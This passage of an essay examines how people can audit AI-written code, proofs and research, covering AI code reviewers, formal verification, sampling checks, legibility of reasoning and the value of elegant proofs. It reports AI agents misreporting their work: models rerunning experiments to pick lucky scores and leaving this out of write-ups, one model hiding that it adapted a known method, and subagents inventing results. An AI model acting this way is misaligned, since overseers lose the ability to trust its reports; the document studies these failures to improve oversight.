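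*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested how labelling code as AI-generated affects the way people review it. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code before modern AI coding tools existed, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The way their eyes moved across the text, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. The experiment did not measure how many faults reviewers found, so the extra time may not have helped them find more.

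The labels included the prompt, and 14 of the 32 used it, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Including the prompt is an easy way to tell reviewers some of what the code was meant to do, which reviewers of AI code often say they don't know. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an industrial system that goes further by attaching a record of the agent's steps and the test results to each patch it submits.

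Open-source projects have adopted stricter rules as well. Among the projects Raskin and colleagues studied, typescript-eslint allows AI-written code but asks for a description written by a person. Hugging Face's transformers library does not accept AI-written work from first-time contributors, and click, a Python library, does not accept it at all. The hosting site Codeberg has banned AI-written contributions.

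Such rules give maintainers a quick reason to reject a pull request. Slop pull requests typically stayed open for about six hours, and projects merged fewer than 1% of them. However, there is no before-and-after comparison of the rules, and they are hard to enforce when contributors don't disclose AI use. In 117 cases the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-written. A rule applied on that basis will sometimes turn away a person whose code was merely unusual, and it may also turn away correct code that would have been easy to check.

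### What an AI reviewer adds

If AI systems write more code than people can read, they might also review it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that each of the company's engineers produced three times as much code as a year earlier, and that reviewers were skimming many pull requests. If review hours stayed the same, reviewers would have a third as much time for each line. The company now runs a team of AI reviewers on nearly every pull request, and the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

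According to InfoQ (2026), the AI reviewers found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Reviews took about 20 minutes. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

These figures come from the company that sells the product, and they cover only what the system reported. Engineers may ignore false alarms without marking them, and they can't mark faults that the system missed. To measure the effect on defects, the company would have to compare how many faults reached users before and after the system was introduced, for similar amounts of code. The practitioners whose writings Agarwal and colleagues analysed disagree about how well AI reviewers find faults. Some report that they catch most planted bugs, while others complain that the tools comment on style and miss faults that appear only when the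 software is busy.

An AI reviewer, like an extra kernel for Lean, is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first checker. If a person and an AI reviewer each catch 80% of faults, together they catch 96% if they miss faults independently, but only 80% if they miss the same ones. The person may also read less carefully because a machine has already looked. A model that reviews its own code, or that of a closely related model, may well miss some of the faults that were missed when the code was written.

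AI reviewers have already replaced some human reading of code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests in the same projects. Among those with a recorded review, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' requests and 25% of the human ones, while AI alone reviewed more than half of each group. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' requests were instructions to an agent rather than remarks about the code. Some maintainers will have read the code without commenting, so these figures understate how much people read.

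Anthropic's system does not approve changes. A person still does, and must judge some things that lie outside the code. A reviewer of the bitonic sorter could ask an AI system whether the swaps are right, and would probably get a good answer. But whether the project needs its own sorting routine, when Python already has one, depends on plans and preferences that may not be written down. Maintainers closed many of the slop pull requests for reasons like this. If the routine fails next year, the project will also need someone who understands it well enough to repair it, or who at least accepted responsibility for merging it.

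### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification could spare reviewers the hardest part of their work. Verifying a sorting routine means proving two statements about its output for every possible input: each number is no larger than the next, and the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The second statement is needed because a routine that deleted everything would satisfy the first.

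If an AI system supplied such a proof for the bitonic sorter and a proof assistant accepted it, the reviewer could skip the argument about lists that rise and fall. A one-letter slip like the one above would make the proof fail, even if the test suite missed it. The reviewer would need to read only the two statements and the condition that the length is a power of two, and confirm that the rest of the program meets that condition.

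Trying to prove code correct has revealed faults that years of use had not. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that Java's standard sorting routine never crashes. They found that it could crash on certain very long lists, and proved that a corrected version would not.

Sorting is unusually easy to specify. When requirements keep changing, as they do for a payroll system, there may be no stable statement to prove. When someone changes the sorter, the old proof no longer applies, although an AI system that can write the first proof can probably write the next one. The reviewer of a verified program still has to decide whether it is fast enough and whether the proved statements are the right ones.

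## Auditing scientific results reached by unfamiliar routes

No program can certify a scientific analysis the way Lean certifies a proof, because scientists work from measurements, which may be faulty, and draw conclusions that go beyond them. An auditor has to check how the data were selected and cleaned, what the code does with them, and whether the results support the conclusion, or else repeat the work or test its results.

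Suppose an AI system builds a program that detects a disease from scans and tests it on 1,000 scans. By mistake, 200 of these were also in the training data. The program has memorised those 200 and gets them all right, but it guesses on the other 800 and gets half right. Its accuracy is (200 + 400)/1,000, or 60%, although it has learned nothing useful. The code runs without an error, and anyone who reruns it gets 60% again. To find the mistake, an auditor must read the code that divides the scans or test the program on new ones.

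AI research agents do make mistakes of this kind. *RankEvolve* (Yan, 2026) lists leaked test data, missing normalisation and disconnected settings among the faults that can silently ruin an expensive experiment. On its benchmark, the best single coding agent passed every check 45.8% of the time. When agents from different companies reviewed and repaired each other's work, the rate rose to 62.5%, but the result still had a silent critical defect 10.4% of the time.

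Scientists can write checkers for particular kinds of result, but these get far less scrutiny than Lean's kernel. The agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran on optimisation theory wrote numerical certificates for a separate program to check, and at first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent then found that the checker had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck, though nobody showed that the others were false. A new run certified 203.

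### When people can test the output directly

A derivation's obscurity matters much less if people can test its result, for example by making a proposed molecule or comparing a forecast with what happens.

Vals AI's *rsi index* includes a task that gives AI agents 24 hours to write a program that compresses a fixed body of data. The evaluators run the program in a clean sandbox, where it must rebuild the data byte for byte, and they count the size of the compressed file plus any software it needs. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 1.2505 bits per byte, close to the 1.2435 of an established compressor. People can trust that number without understanding the method, but they need to check that the scoring rules count the software's size, because otherwise an agent could hide some of the data there. The agents could also see the data while they worked, so the score is weak evidence of how well their programs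 would compress anything else.

When results vary from run to run, one test isn't enough. In a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* measured each AI-written solution over 200 runs. The average of 200 independent runs varies about 14 times less than a single run, so luck has little effect. Repeating the test doesn't expose a program that exploits a loophole in the rules, because the loophole works every time.

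Designs for large instruments are harder to test. In 2025 the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 designs for gravitational-wave detectors that an AI search program had found. In simulations, the designs outperformed the best existing plans for the next generation of detectors. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the program's early designs were incomprehensible, and it took his team months to work out what the program was doing. It had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before reaching the sensor. The team eventually connected the ring with an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had proposed decades earlier but nobody had tried.

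The design had already worked in simulation, but a search program may exploit a flaw in the simulator as readily as a real physical effect, and a full-size detector is extremely expensive. The link to known theory gave the physicists a separate reason to believe in the design before anyone built it. Another of Krenn's programs had proposed a surprisingly simple way to entangle particles of light. There was less need for a separate reason to believe in that design because it was a tabletop experiment, and a group at Nanjing University built it and found that it worked.

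### Teaching experts a machine's ideas

Adhikari's team had to work out the unfamiliar idea for themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract such ideas from the program AlphaZero and teach them to four of the world's top chess grandmasters. AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself.

Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, which marks a direction in the network's internal description of a position. For each concept they looked for the v that minimises

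|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

while still satisfying constraints that tie it to the concept. Keeping this sum small pushes many of the entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it and use it, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

The grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves with no explanation in words. Afterwards, they were better at finding the moves it would choose. In one position, most players would keep attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood plans like this one.

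This is encouraging for auditors because it means experts can learn at least some ideas that no person taught the machine. We can't infer from it how many such ideas people could learn, since Schut and colleagues selected teachable concepts and exceptional players. They also measured improvement against each player's own earlier performance, so practice may explain some of it.

An auditor also has to notice when the machine is wrong, which the experiment didn't measure because the grandmasters succeeded when they agreed with AlphaZero. A test of this skill would include positions in which AlphaZero's plan fails and count how often the players rejected it.

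### Sampling a long report

Many scientific claims have no direct test and rest entirely on a long analysis. Kosmos, an AI system for analysing scientific data, produces such claims. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in an average run. It then summarises its findings in a few reports, citing a paper or the underlying code for every statement.

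To measure accuracy, scientists checked 102 statements from three reports. They did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They did their own analysis or literature search and marked each statement as supported or refuted. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Checked | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
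| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The interpretations are the least reliable, and they are usually what a reader most wants to know. Only 19 were evaluated, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The company that makes Kosmos also chose the three reports. When an unclear statement left an evaluator unsure, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, so the figures don't fully reflect the difficulty an ordinary reader would have.

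One of the weaker interpretations came from a study of cooled mouse brains. Kosmos analysed an unpublished dataset and matched the original scientists' measurements almost perfectly, but it also concluded that the brain cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. The data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, and telling these processes apart would take measurements over time. The code was correct, so a reader had to know what that type of data can establish to catch the problem.

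Mitchener and colleagues add that Kosmos tends to invent unusual measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. It also tends to treat statistically significant results as if they were scientifically important.

Mitchener and colleagues allow two hours for each of a run's 166 data analyses and 15 minutes for each paper, so repeating a whole run by hand would take about 707 hours, or four months of work. Scientists who collaborated on the project put it at about six months. A typical finding contains 25 claims drawn from eight or nine agent sessions, so checking one finding by redoing those sessions at two hours each would take 16 to 18 hours. At the overall accuracy rate, about five of the 25 claims would be wrong.

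### Auditing two AI-written papers

Accurate statements don't necessarily add up to good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

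Reviewers who had spent months on the same questions needed days to judge the papers. Separately, the research team read the raw records of the agents' sessions and all the code the agents had saved. The team found no significant cheating. It did find five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent had caught all five before the final draft. The agents had also supplied a single script that reproduced every result.

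The faults were in the choice of experiments and the reasoning. One agent had to design a detector that warns when a prediction model becomes less accurate on new data. It tried six approaches, gave up on each within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model don't help detect the decline. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that the signals it had tried don't work, so its individual results were probably right, but he called the general conclusion "a huge leap". He also recognised the recommended detector as essentially an existing method, and noticed that the main text and an appendix described it differently.

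The other agent trained language models to write in styles such as formal or cheerful. It measured success mostly by counting words typical of each style, but the training text was full of those words, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. The reviewer, David Africa, called the measure "potentially circular".

Both papers were also hard to read, even though the researchers had asked the agents to rewrite inscrutable first versions. Nguyen could not quickly tell what was important.

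AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own, and finds that reviewers who also examine the underlying materials find more failures. The other AI reviewers were stricter, but Kirgis and colleagues had two bad papers and no good ones, so they couldn't tell whether these reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

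The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to establish how often agents fail, and stronger models have appeared since. But the reviewers' main objections were specific enough for others to check. Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. Kirgis and colleagues note that two committees judging the same papers for a major AI conference disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

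### When the write-up overstates the result

The agents in that study were mostly candid about their failures, but Owen and Bye (2026) found the opposite in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Their organisation, Epoch AI, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had not seen.

When progress stalled, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reran nearly identical training runs and used the best scores. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 53 on average, which looks like an improvement. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all.

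The researchers therefore had to check every result. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared the methods after similar training times and excluded the reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were, although the models' reasoning showed which earlier work they had used.

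A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by adapting the human method, but did not disclose this. It had probably seen the method in training, and the researchers noticed that it had searched the code for the method's name. Testing the finished method could not have shown whether Astra had invented it or remembered it.

### Replication, spot checks and preregistered tests

Auditing everything this closely would use up much of the time that AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Cheaper checks can replace some of the reading, but they catch different faults:

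| Fault | Rerunning the code with new random numbers | Testing on new data | Reading the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score chosen from many lucky runs | Usually catches it | Usually catches it | Catches it if the records are complete |
| Test data leaked into training | Misses it | Catches it | Can catch it |
| Circular measure | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Conclusion too broad for the evidence | Misses it | Sometimes catches it | Can catch it |
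| Old method presented as new | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it, if the reader knows the field |

Rerunning an analysis is the easiest way to check it, and agents can do this for work that people would never bother to repeat. But the script in Kirgis and colleagues' study would have reproduced every number in two papers that deserved rejection.

New data test a finding much better than repeated analyses of the original data do. Kosmos proposed that certain neurons in the ageing mouse brain lose proteins called flippases, which makes immune cells more likely to remove the neurons. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's data, although the effect was smaller. To check a different finding, a sudden decline in proteins around diseased neurons, they ran their data analysis agent five times on the original data, and all five runs supported it. This is weaker evidence,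 because the agent's instructions included the expected result and repeated runs of one system tend to share mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes.

Spot checks are good for estimating how reliable a system is. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models change. If 5% of the claims were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors less than one time in 20, so an error-free sample of that size is good evidence that the rate is lower. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 1% requires an error-free sample of about 300 claims.

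Even when the average error rate is low, a single report may be wrong about the claim that matters most, so its auditor should choose which statements to check. In the Kosmos sample, checking only the 19 interpretations would have found eight of the 21 errors, compared with about four for 19 statements chosen at random.

Preregistration means recording which data, measure and number of runs an experiment will use before it begins. If Epoch AI's models had been allowed only one final run per method, repeating runs to get a lucky score would have been useless. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model registered its hypotheses in advance and reported that they had failed. But a preregistered experiment can still use a circular measure, and an agent that controls its own records could change them afterwards.

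It is safer if someone other than the agent keeps the plan and the test data until the agent has submitted its method. Forecasts have this protection automatically, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. But for a disease with only a few dozen known patients, there may be no data to hold back, in which case somebody has to read the analysis.

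## Whether shorter or more elegant work is easier to check

When somebody has to read an analysis or a proof, a shorter one looks like an obvious improvement. In the simple model of an audit, fewer pages give the reader a better chance of finding a flaw. But authors can also shorten a text by leaving out steps, and the reader then has to work these out. If a text has L pages that take c hours each, and omits m steps that take the reader r hours each to reconstruct, a full check takes

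T = cL + mr.

Suppose a 10-page proof takes half an hour per page to read and omits six steps that each take two hours to reconstruct. Checking it takes 5 + 12 = 17 hours. A 16-page version that includes those steps takes only eight hours at the same reading speed. Cutting repetition shortens a proof without making it harder to check, but cutting a necessary step shortens it only slightly and may leave the checker another step to reconstruct.

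The best length for a proof depends on the reader, since a specialist may take seconds to fill a gap that would stop a student for a day. Experts also call proofs elegant for being ingenious or surprising, and these qualities need not make a proof easier to check.

### A smaller model as the reader

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how useful chains of thought are to a weaker reader. They collected 84,396 chains from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, logic puzzles from law school admission tests and graduate-level science questions. They gave small models the opening of a chain that had reached the right answer and asked them to finish the problem.

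Transfer utility is the small model's average success rate over openings of different lengths:

transfer utility = average of μ(x) for x = 2%, 4%, …, 100%,

where μ(x) is the share of problems the small model gets right after seeing the first x% of the steps.

For example, suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. One solution has four steps:

1. Add the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5, then subtract the multiples of 15, which this counts twice.
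2. There are 33 multiples of 3.
3. There are 20 multiples of 5.
4. There are 6 multiples of 15, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

Suppose a solution has four steps, and a small model fails after seeing only the first step but succeeds after seeing the first two, three or four. Its average success rate across these four cases is 75%. Another solution has two steps, "use inclusion–exclusion" and "the answer is 47". If the small model doesn't know what inclusion–exclusion is, it succeeds only after seeing the second step, so its average is 50%.

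A solution that began with "the answer is 47" would score 100%, although nobody could check it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the small model's first successes were spread through the text. When they recalculated transfer utility using only openings that ended before the correct answer first appeared, the models' ranking stayed similar.

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but ranked 11th out of 12 for transfer utility. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for transfer utility and was among the four most accurate models.

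Longer chains of thought generally helped the small models more, with a correlation of 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average and came second, while Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 and came seventh. Part of this correlation may come from measuring the openings as percentages, since the first 20% of an average OpenReasoning-32B text is about 1,140 tokens, more than an entire average Gemma-3-12B text. But when Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, the ranking stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two rankings.

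### Finishing a solution and checking it

A model that can continue a solution may not be able to find a mistake in it, so Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to mark complete chains of thought as right or wrong. Some of the wrong chains contained the models' own mistakes, and others contained an error that Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted.

In mathematics, transfer utility predicted successful checking quite well. With Phi-3-Mini as the checker, it had a correlation of about 0.8 with a score that rewards catching wrong solutions and penalises false alarms. Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's own mistakes, but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Adjusting for length lowered the correlation to 0.75 for inserted errors and 0.58 for natural ones, and the 0.58 could be due to chance.

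Phi-3-Mini could solve only about 21% of the mathematics problems, but when it judged solutions with inserted errors, its average accuracy on right and wrong solutions was 86.5%. This suggests that a reader can check some work they couldn't have produced, which is encouraging for oversight. However, inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, and accuracy was 79.3% when the errors were natural.

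The results were weaker elsewhere. On logic puzzles with inserted errors, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On science questions, transfer utility predicted nothing after controlling for length, and the small models did little better than guessing. A reader can recalculate a sum from the text alone but needs some knowledge of chemistry to notice a false statement about a molecule.

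The weakest checker, Llama-3.2-1B, was less accurate on solutions with higher transfer utility when the mathematics errors were inserted (correlation −0.61). Its accuracy there was below random guessing, so a more helpful text may make no difference to a reader who can't check it at all.

Roytburg and colleagues tested three open reward models, which score a model's responses during training, on problems that all 12 models had solved. The reward models' scores had close to zero correlation with transfer utility. A developer who trained a model to score highly on these reward models would therefore have little reason to expect more helpful reasoning.

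These experiments didn't include human readers, but the hurried human judges in OpenAI's prover-verifier study also did well with solutions that spelled out each calculation and were not especially short.

### Coherent answers after garbled reasoning

A well-written answer can follow poorly written reasoning. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their chains of thought, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, where people might most want to inspect it.

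Jose also cut off chains of thought where they became illegible, and accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible text seemed to help the models. But this experiment compared illegible reasoning with no further reasoning, so it doesn't show that illegible reasoning works better than clear reasoning.

Another researcher later repeated the R1 test with Jose's code but used a different company to host the model. GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was in three answers to each of 100 science questions. The average score was 2.28, compared with 4.30 in the paper. No answer scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of those in the original data scored 7 or more.

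R1 also made fewer mistakes in the rerun, with an error rate of 29% compared with 40% in the original data. On the questions with the most garbled reasoning, the error rate fell from 78% to 48%. The first provider had probably set the model up badly, which would explain both the garbled text and the extra mistakes.

Jose found the rerun convincing, agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and regretted not checking which providers were running the model properly. Jose still thought illegible text might help a model, even if clear text would help it more. The rerun covered only R1, so it doesn't show whether the results for the other 13 models hold.

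### How mathematicians check proofs

Mathematicians do not usually check every line with equal care. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, nearly all journal editors. They said refereeing a paper took eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent weeks on one. Referees first try to see the overall structure, then concentrate on the key places and anything suspicious. They may skip a step if they are confident they could prove it themselves.

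Referees rarely find a plain mistake; more often, they can't follow a passage because something is missing. Mathematicians normally omit routine steps, since a proof that included them all would be too long to take in. But a gap can also hide a serious error, and the referee may have to ask the author to fill it. These gaps may therefore take more effort to check than anything written in a short paper.

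Mathematicians' eye movements don't entirely match these accounts. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* found no evidence that experts skim research papers before reading them closely. An earlier experiment, *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012), found that mathematicians looked back and forth between lines more than undergraduates did, while undergraduates spent more of their time on surface features. The mathematicians were presumably working out how one line followed from another. The accounts and the eye-movement data could both be right, because a person can look at every line and verify only some of them.

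*Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, based partly on interviews with nine mathematicians, identifies three strategies: reading line by line, reading in modules, and trusting others who have read the proof. A new AI-written proof may have no earlier readers to trust.

Experts can disagree about even a short argument. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Most who accepted the proof did not change their minds when they saw an objection other mathematicians had raised.

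Disagreement on this scale is probably not typical. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who strongly agreed that the ones using standard methods were valid but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. This suggests that a familiar form of argument may help experts agree more than brevity does.

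### Whether beautiful proofs are simple

Many mathematicians think that beauty and simplicity go together. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) defends a version of this view, using Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply the primes in any finite list and add 1, none of them divides the result, so the result's prime factors are missing from the list. The essay argues that such a proof is short because it has found the right way to divide the problem, not because it skips steps.

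Euclid's proof is certainly easy to check, but it may not be typical of proofs that people find beautiful. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read. The participants rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. These are some of the correlations with "beautiful":

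| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| Elegant | 0.75 |
| Ingenious | 0.60 |
| Enlightening | 0.57 |
| Clear | 0.27 |
| Careful | 0.25 |
| Simple | 0.08 |
| Tedious | −0.24 |

The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was small enough that it could easily be due to chance. "Elegant" correlated only slightly more strongly with "simple", at 0.15. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that people associate beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember, and so come to mind first as examples of beautiful proofs.

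The much stronger link with "enlightening" doesn't necessarily show that beauty helps a checker, because a reader can feel enlightened without having understood the proof. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) gave 146 students Cantor's proof that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. Students who said they understood the proof well tended to give it higher aesthetic ratings (correlation 0.24). But aesthetic ratings had almost no correlation with scores on a comprehension test (0.06) or with the quality of students' written summaries (−0.02).

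Experts might judge their own understanding more accurately than second-year students do, and the study used only one proof. However, things unrelated to correctness influence even experts' sense of beauty. Kinnear and Inglis describe an earlier experiment in which pure mathematicians gave a proof higher aesthetic ratings when told it came from a book of beautiful proofs.

Whether mathematicians agree about beauty seems to depend on how researchers ask them. Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2024), in *Do mathematicians agree about mathematical beauty?*, had people compare mathematical objects and found agreement within and between groups of British and Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, instead asked mathematicians to rate a single proof and found widespread disagreement. *As Thurston Says* reports that the 112 participants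 fell into three groups, one that rated the proof high for beauty and two that rated it low. People may agree on which of two proofs is more beautiful but disagree about whether either is beautiful.

Mathematicians agree more about which proofs explain their results than about which are beautiful. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition, and their judgements matched extremely closely. Explanatory value is therefore easier to measure than beauty, but the experiment didn't test whether explanatory proofs make errors easier to find.

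### When polish hides the hard step

Even good writing can make a checker's work harder. Tao calls the traces of an author's struggles natural friction, as distinct from artificial friction such as typos and poor organisation, which only hinders the reader. AI polishing may remove both and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which frustrated him when he was young but eventually taught him how Bourgain thought. Tao was trying to learn, though, and an auditor with 100 hours may not have time for the same struggle. The warning still fits Greiffenhagen's interviews, since referees who look for the key places in a proof need some way to find them.

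A variation on Euclid's proof shows how smooth writing can hide a fault. The aim is to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, which is true:

> Suppose there are only finitely many such primes. Multiply them together, multiply by 4 and add 1. The result leaves remainder 1, so it has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1. No prime on the list divides the result, so this factor is missing from the list, which is a contradiction.

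The argument is short and elegant, but wrong. A number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 need not have a prime factor that does. For example, 21 leaves remainder 1, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3.

Nearly the same wording gives a valid proof for primes that leave remainder 3. We subtract 1 instead of adding it, so the result leaves remainder 3. It must then have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3, because a product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. The valid and invalid arguments are equally short and read equally well.

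A padded version of the faulty argument might list the first few primes of the right kind, explain at length why none of them divides the result, and add an example. With 5 and 13, the result is 4 × 65 + 1 = 261, which equals 3 × 3 × 29. The prime 29 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and isn't on the list, so the example fits the argument. The additions are all true, but they give the reader more to read, and the example makes the faulty step look right.

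A third version adds only one sentence to the original: "The hard step is that every number above 1 that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1." A reader can test this on 5, which passes, and on 9, which fails because 9 = 3 × 3. The extra sentence makes the text longer and less elegant, but it lets the reader find the fault in under a minute.

The argument can be repaired by doubling the product of the primes, squaring the result and adding 1. The correct proof is longer than the wrong one because it needs an extra lemma, that every odd prime factor of a number of the form n² + 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.

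An author won't mark a gap they don't notice, and a model trained to mislead could use marks like this to draw attention to a harmless step. A checker should therefore start with the marked steps but also look at some unmarked ones.

### Features that help a checker

The evidence supports some features of a text much better than others:

| Feature | Likely effect on checking | Basis |
|---|---|---|
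| No repetition or detours | Helps, because there is less to read | The simple model of an audit |
| Steps the reader couldn't easily supply | Helps | Tests on small models in mathematics; interviews about refereeing |
| Familiar methods | Probably helps experts agree | Judgements of five arguments |
| Hard steps stated and marked | Probably helps, if the marks are honest | Tao's argument and referees' habits |
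| Explanation of why the result holds | May help | Experts agree on which proofs explain, but nobody counted the errors they caught |
| Beauty or ingenuity | Mainly pleases | Almost no link with simplicity, or with students' tested understanding |
| Uniformly smooth prose | Pleases, and can hide a gap | Tao's argument |

None of these studies gave experts the same flawed proof in several versions and counted how many found the flaw. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant one error in a proof, write short, padded and marked versions, assign them at random to mathematicians, and give everyone the same amount of time. They would also need a correct copy of each version, because a style that made readers suspicious of everything would lead them to catch more errors without making them better at telling flawed proofs from correct ones.

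## Whether elegance should be rewarded

Developers have to decide what to reward before anyone knows which way of writing helps experts catch the most errors, and leaving clarity unrewarded is also a decision. Elegance includes brevity, economy of ideas and explanatory force. To encourage it, developers have to find something measurable to reward and make sure the reward doesn't make the work worse in other ways.

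### One writer and many readers

The best argument for rewarding elegance is that one writer can save effort for every later reader. *LeanPolish* (2026) notes that correct machine proofs can contain unused facts, repeated derivations and leftovers from the search for the proof. If the model doesn't delete a useless page, 20 readers who each spend half an hour on it lose ten hours in total. Outcome-based training gives the model the same reward whether or not it deletes the page.

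Few researchers have tried to fill this gap. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, found no well-documented study that rewarded a model for a learned readability score and then measured readability independently. Only 15 of the 124 studies measured any quality besides the ones they were trying to improve, so a team that makes code more secure may not notice that the code has become harder to read. In one project, repeated security fixes produced overengineered programs, and models trained on those programs became less useful.

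### What a reward for clarity could damage

Rewarding clarity could encourage a model to leave out a hard step and write "it follows easily", since that is the easiest way to make the step look clear. It can also reduce accuracy, as the legibility tax in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment showed.

*Beyond Passing Tests* describes REAL, a training method that uses programs that analyse a model's code to decide its reward. When REAL's developers rewarded quality alone, the model wrote empty code or comments, which gave the analysis programs nothing to criticise. The full method also rewards code that works, but on one benchmark the model it trained scored 0.76 on this measure, compared with 0.87 for a model that had only learned from examples. REAL tests maintainability by looking for inconsistent data types, which is a poor measure of whether a person can follow the program.

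Rewarding elegance could also discourage sound but unfamiliar ideas. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this, because the preference is real, not random error. A reward based on their ratings might have discouraged the odd substitutions that settled the Robbins conjecture.

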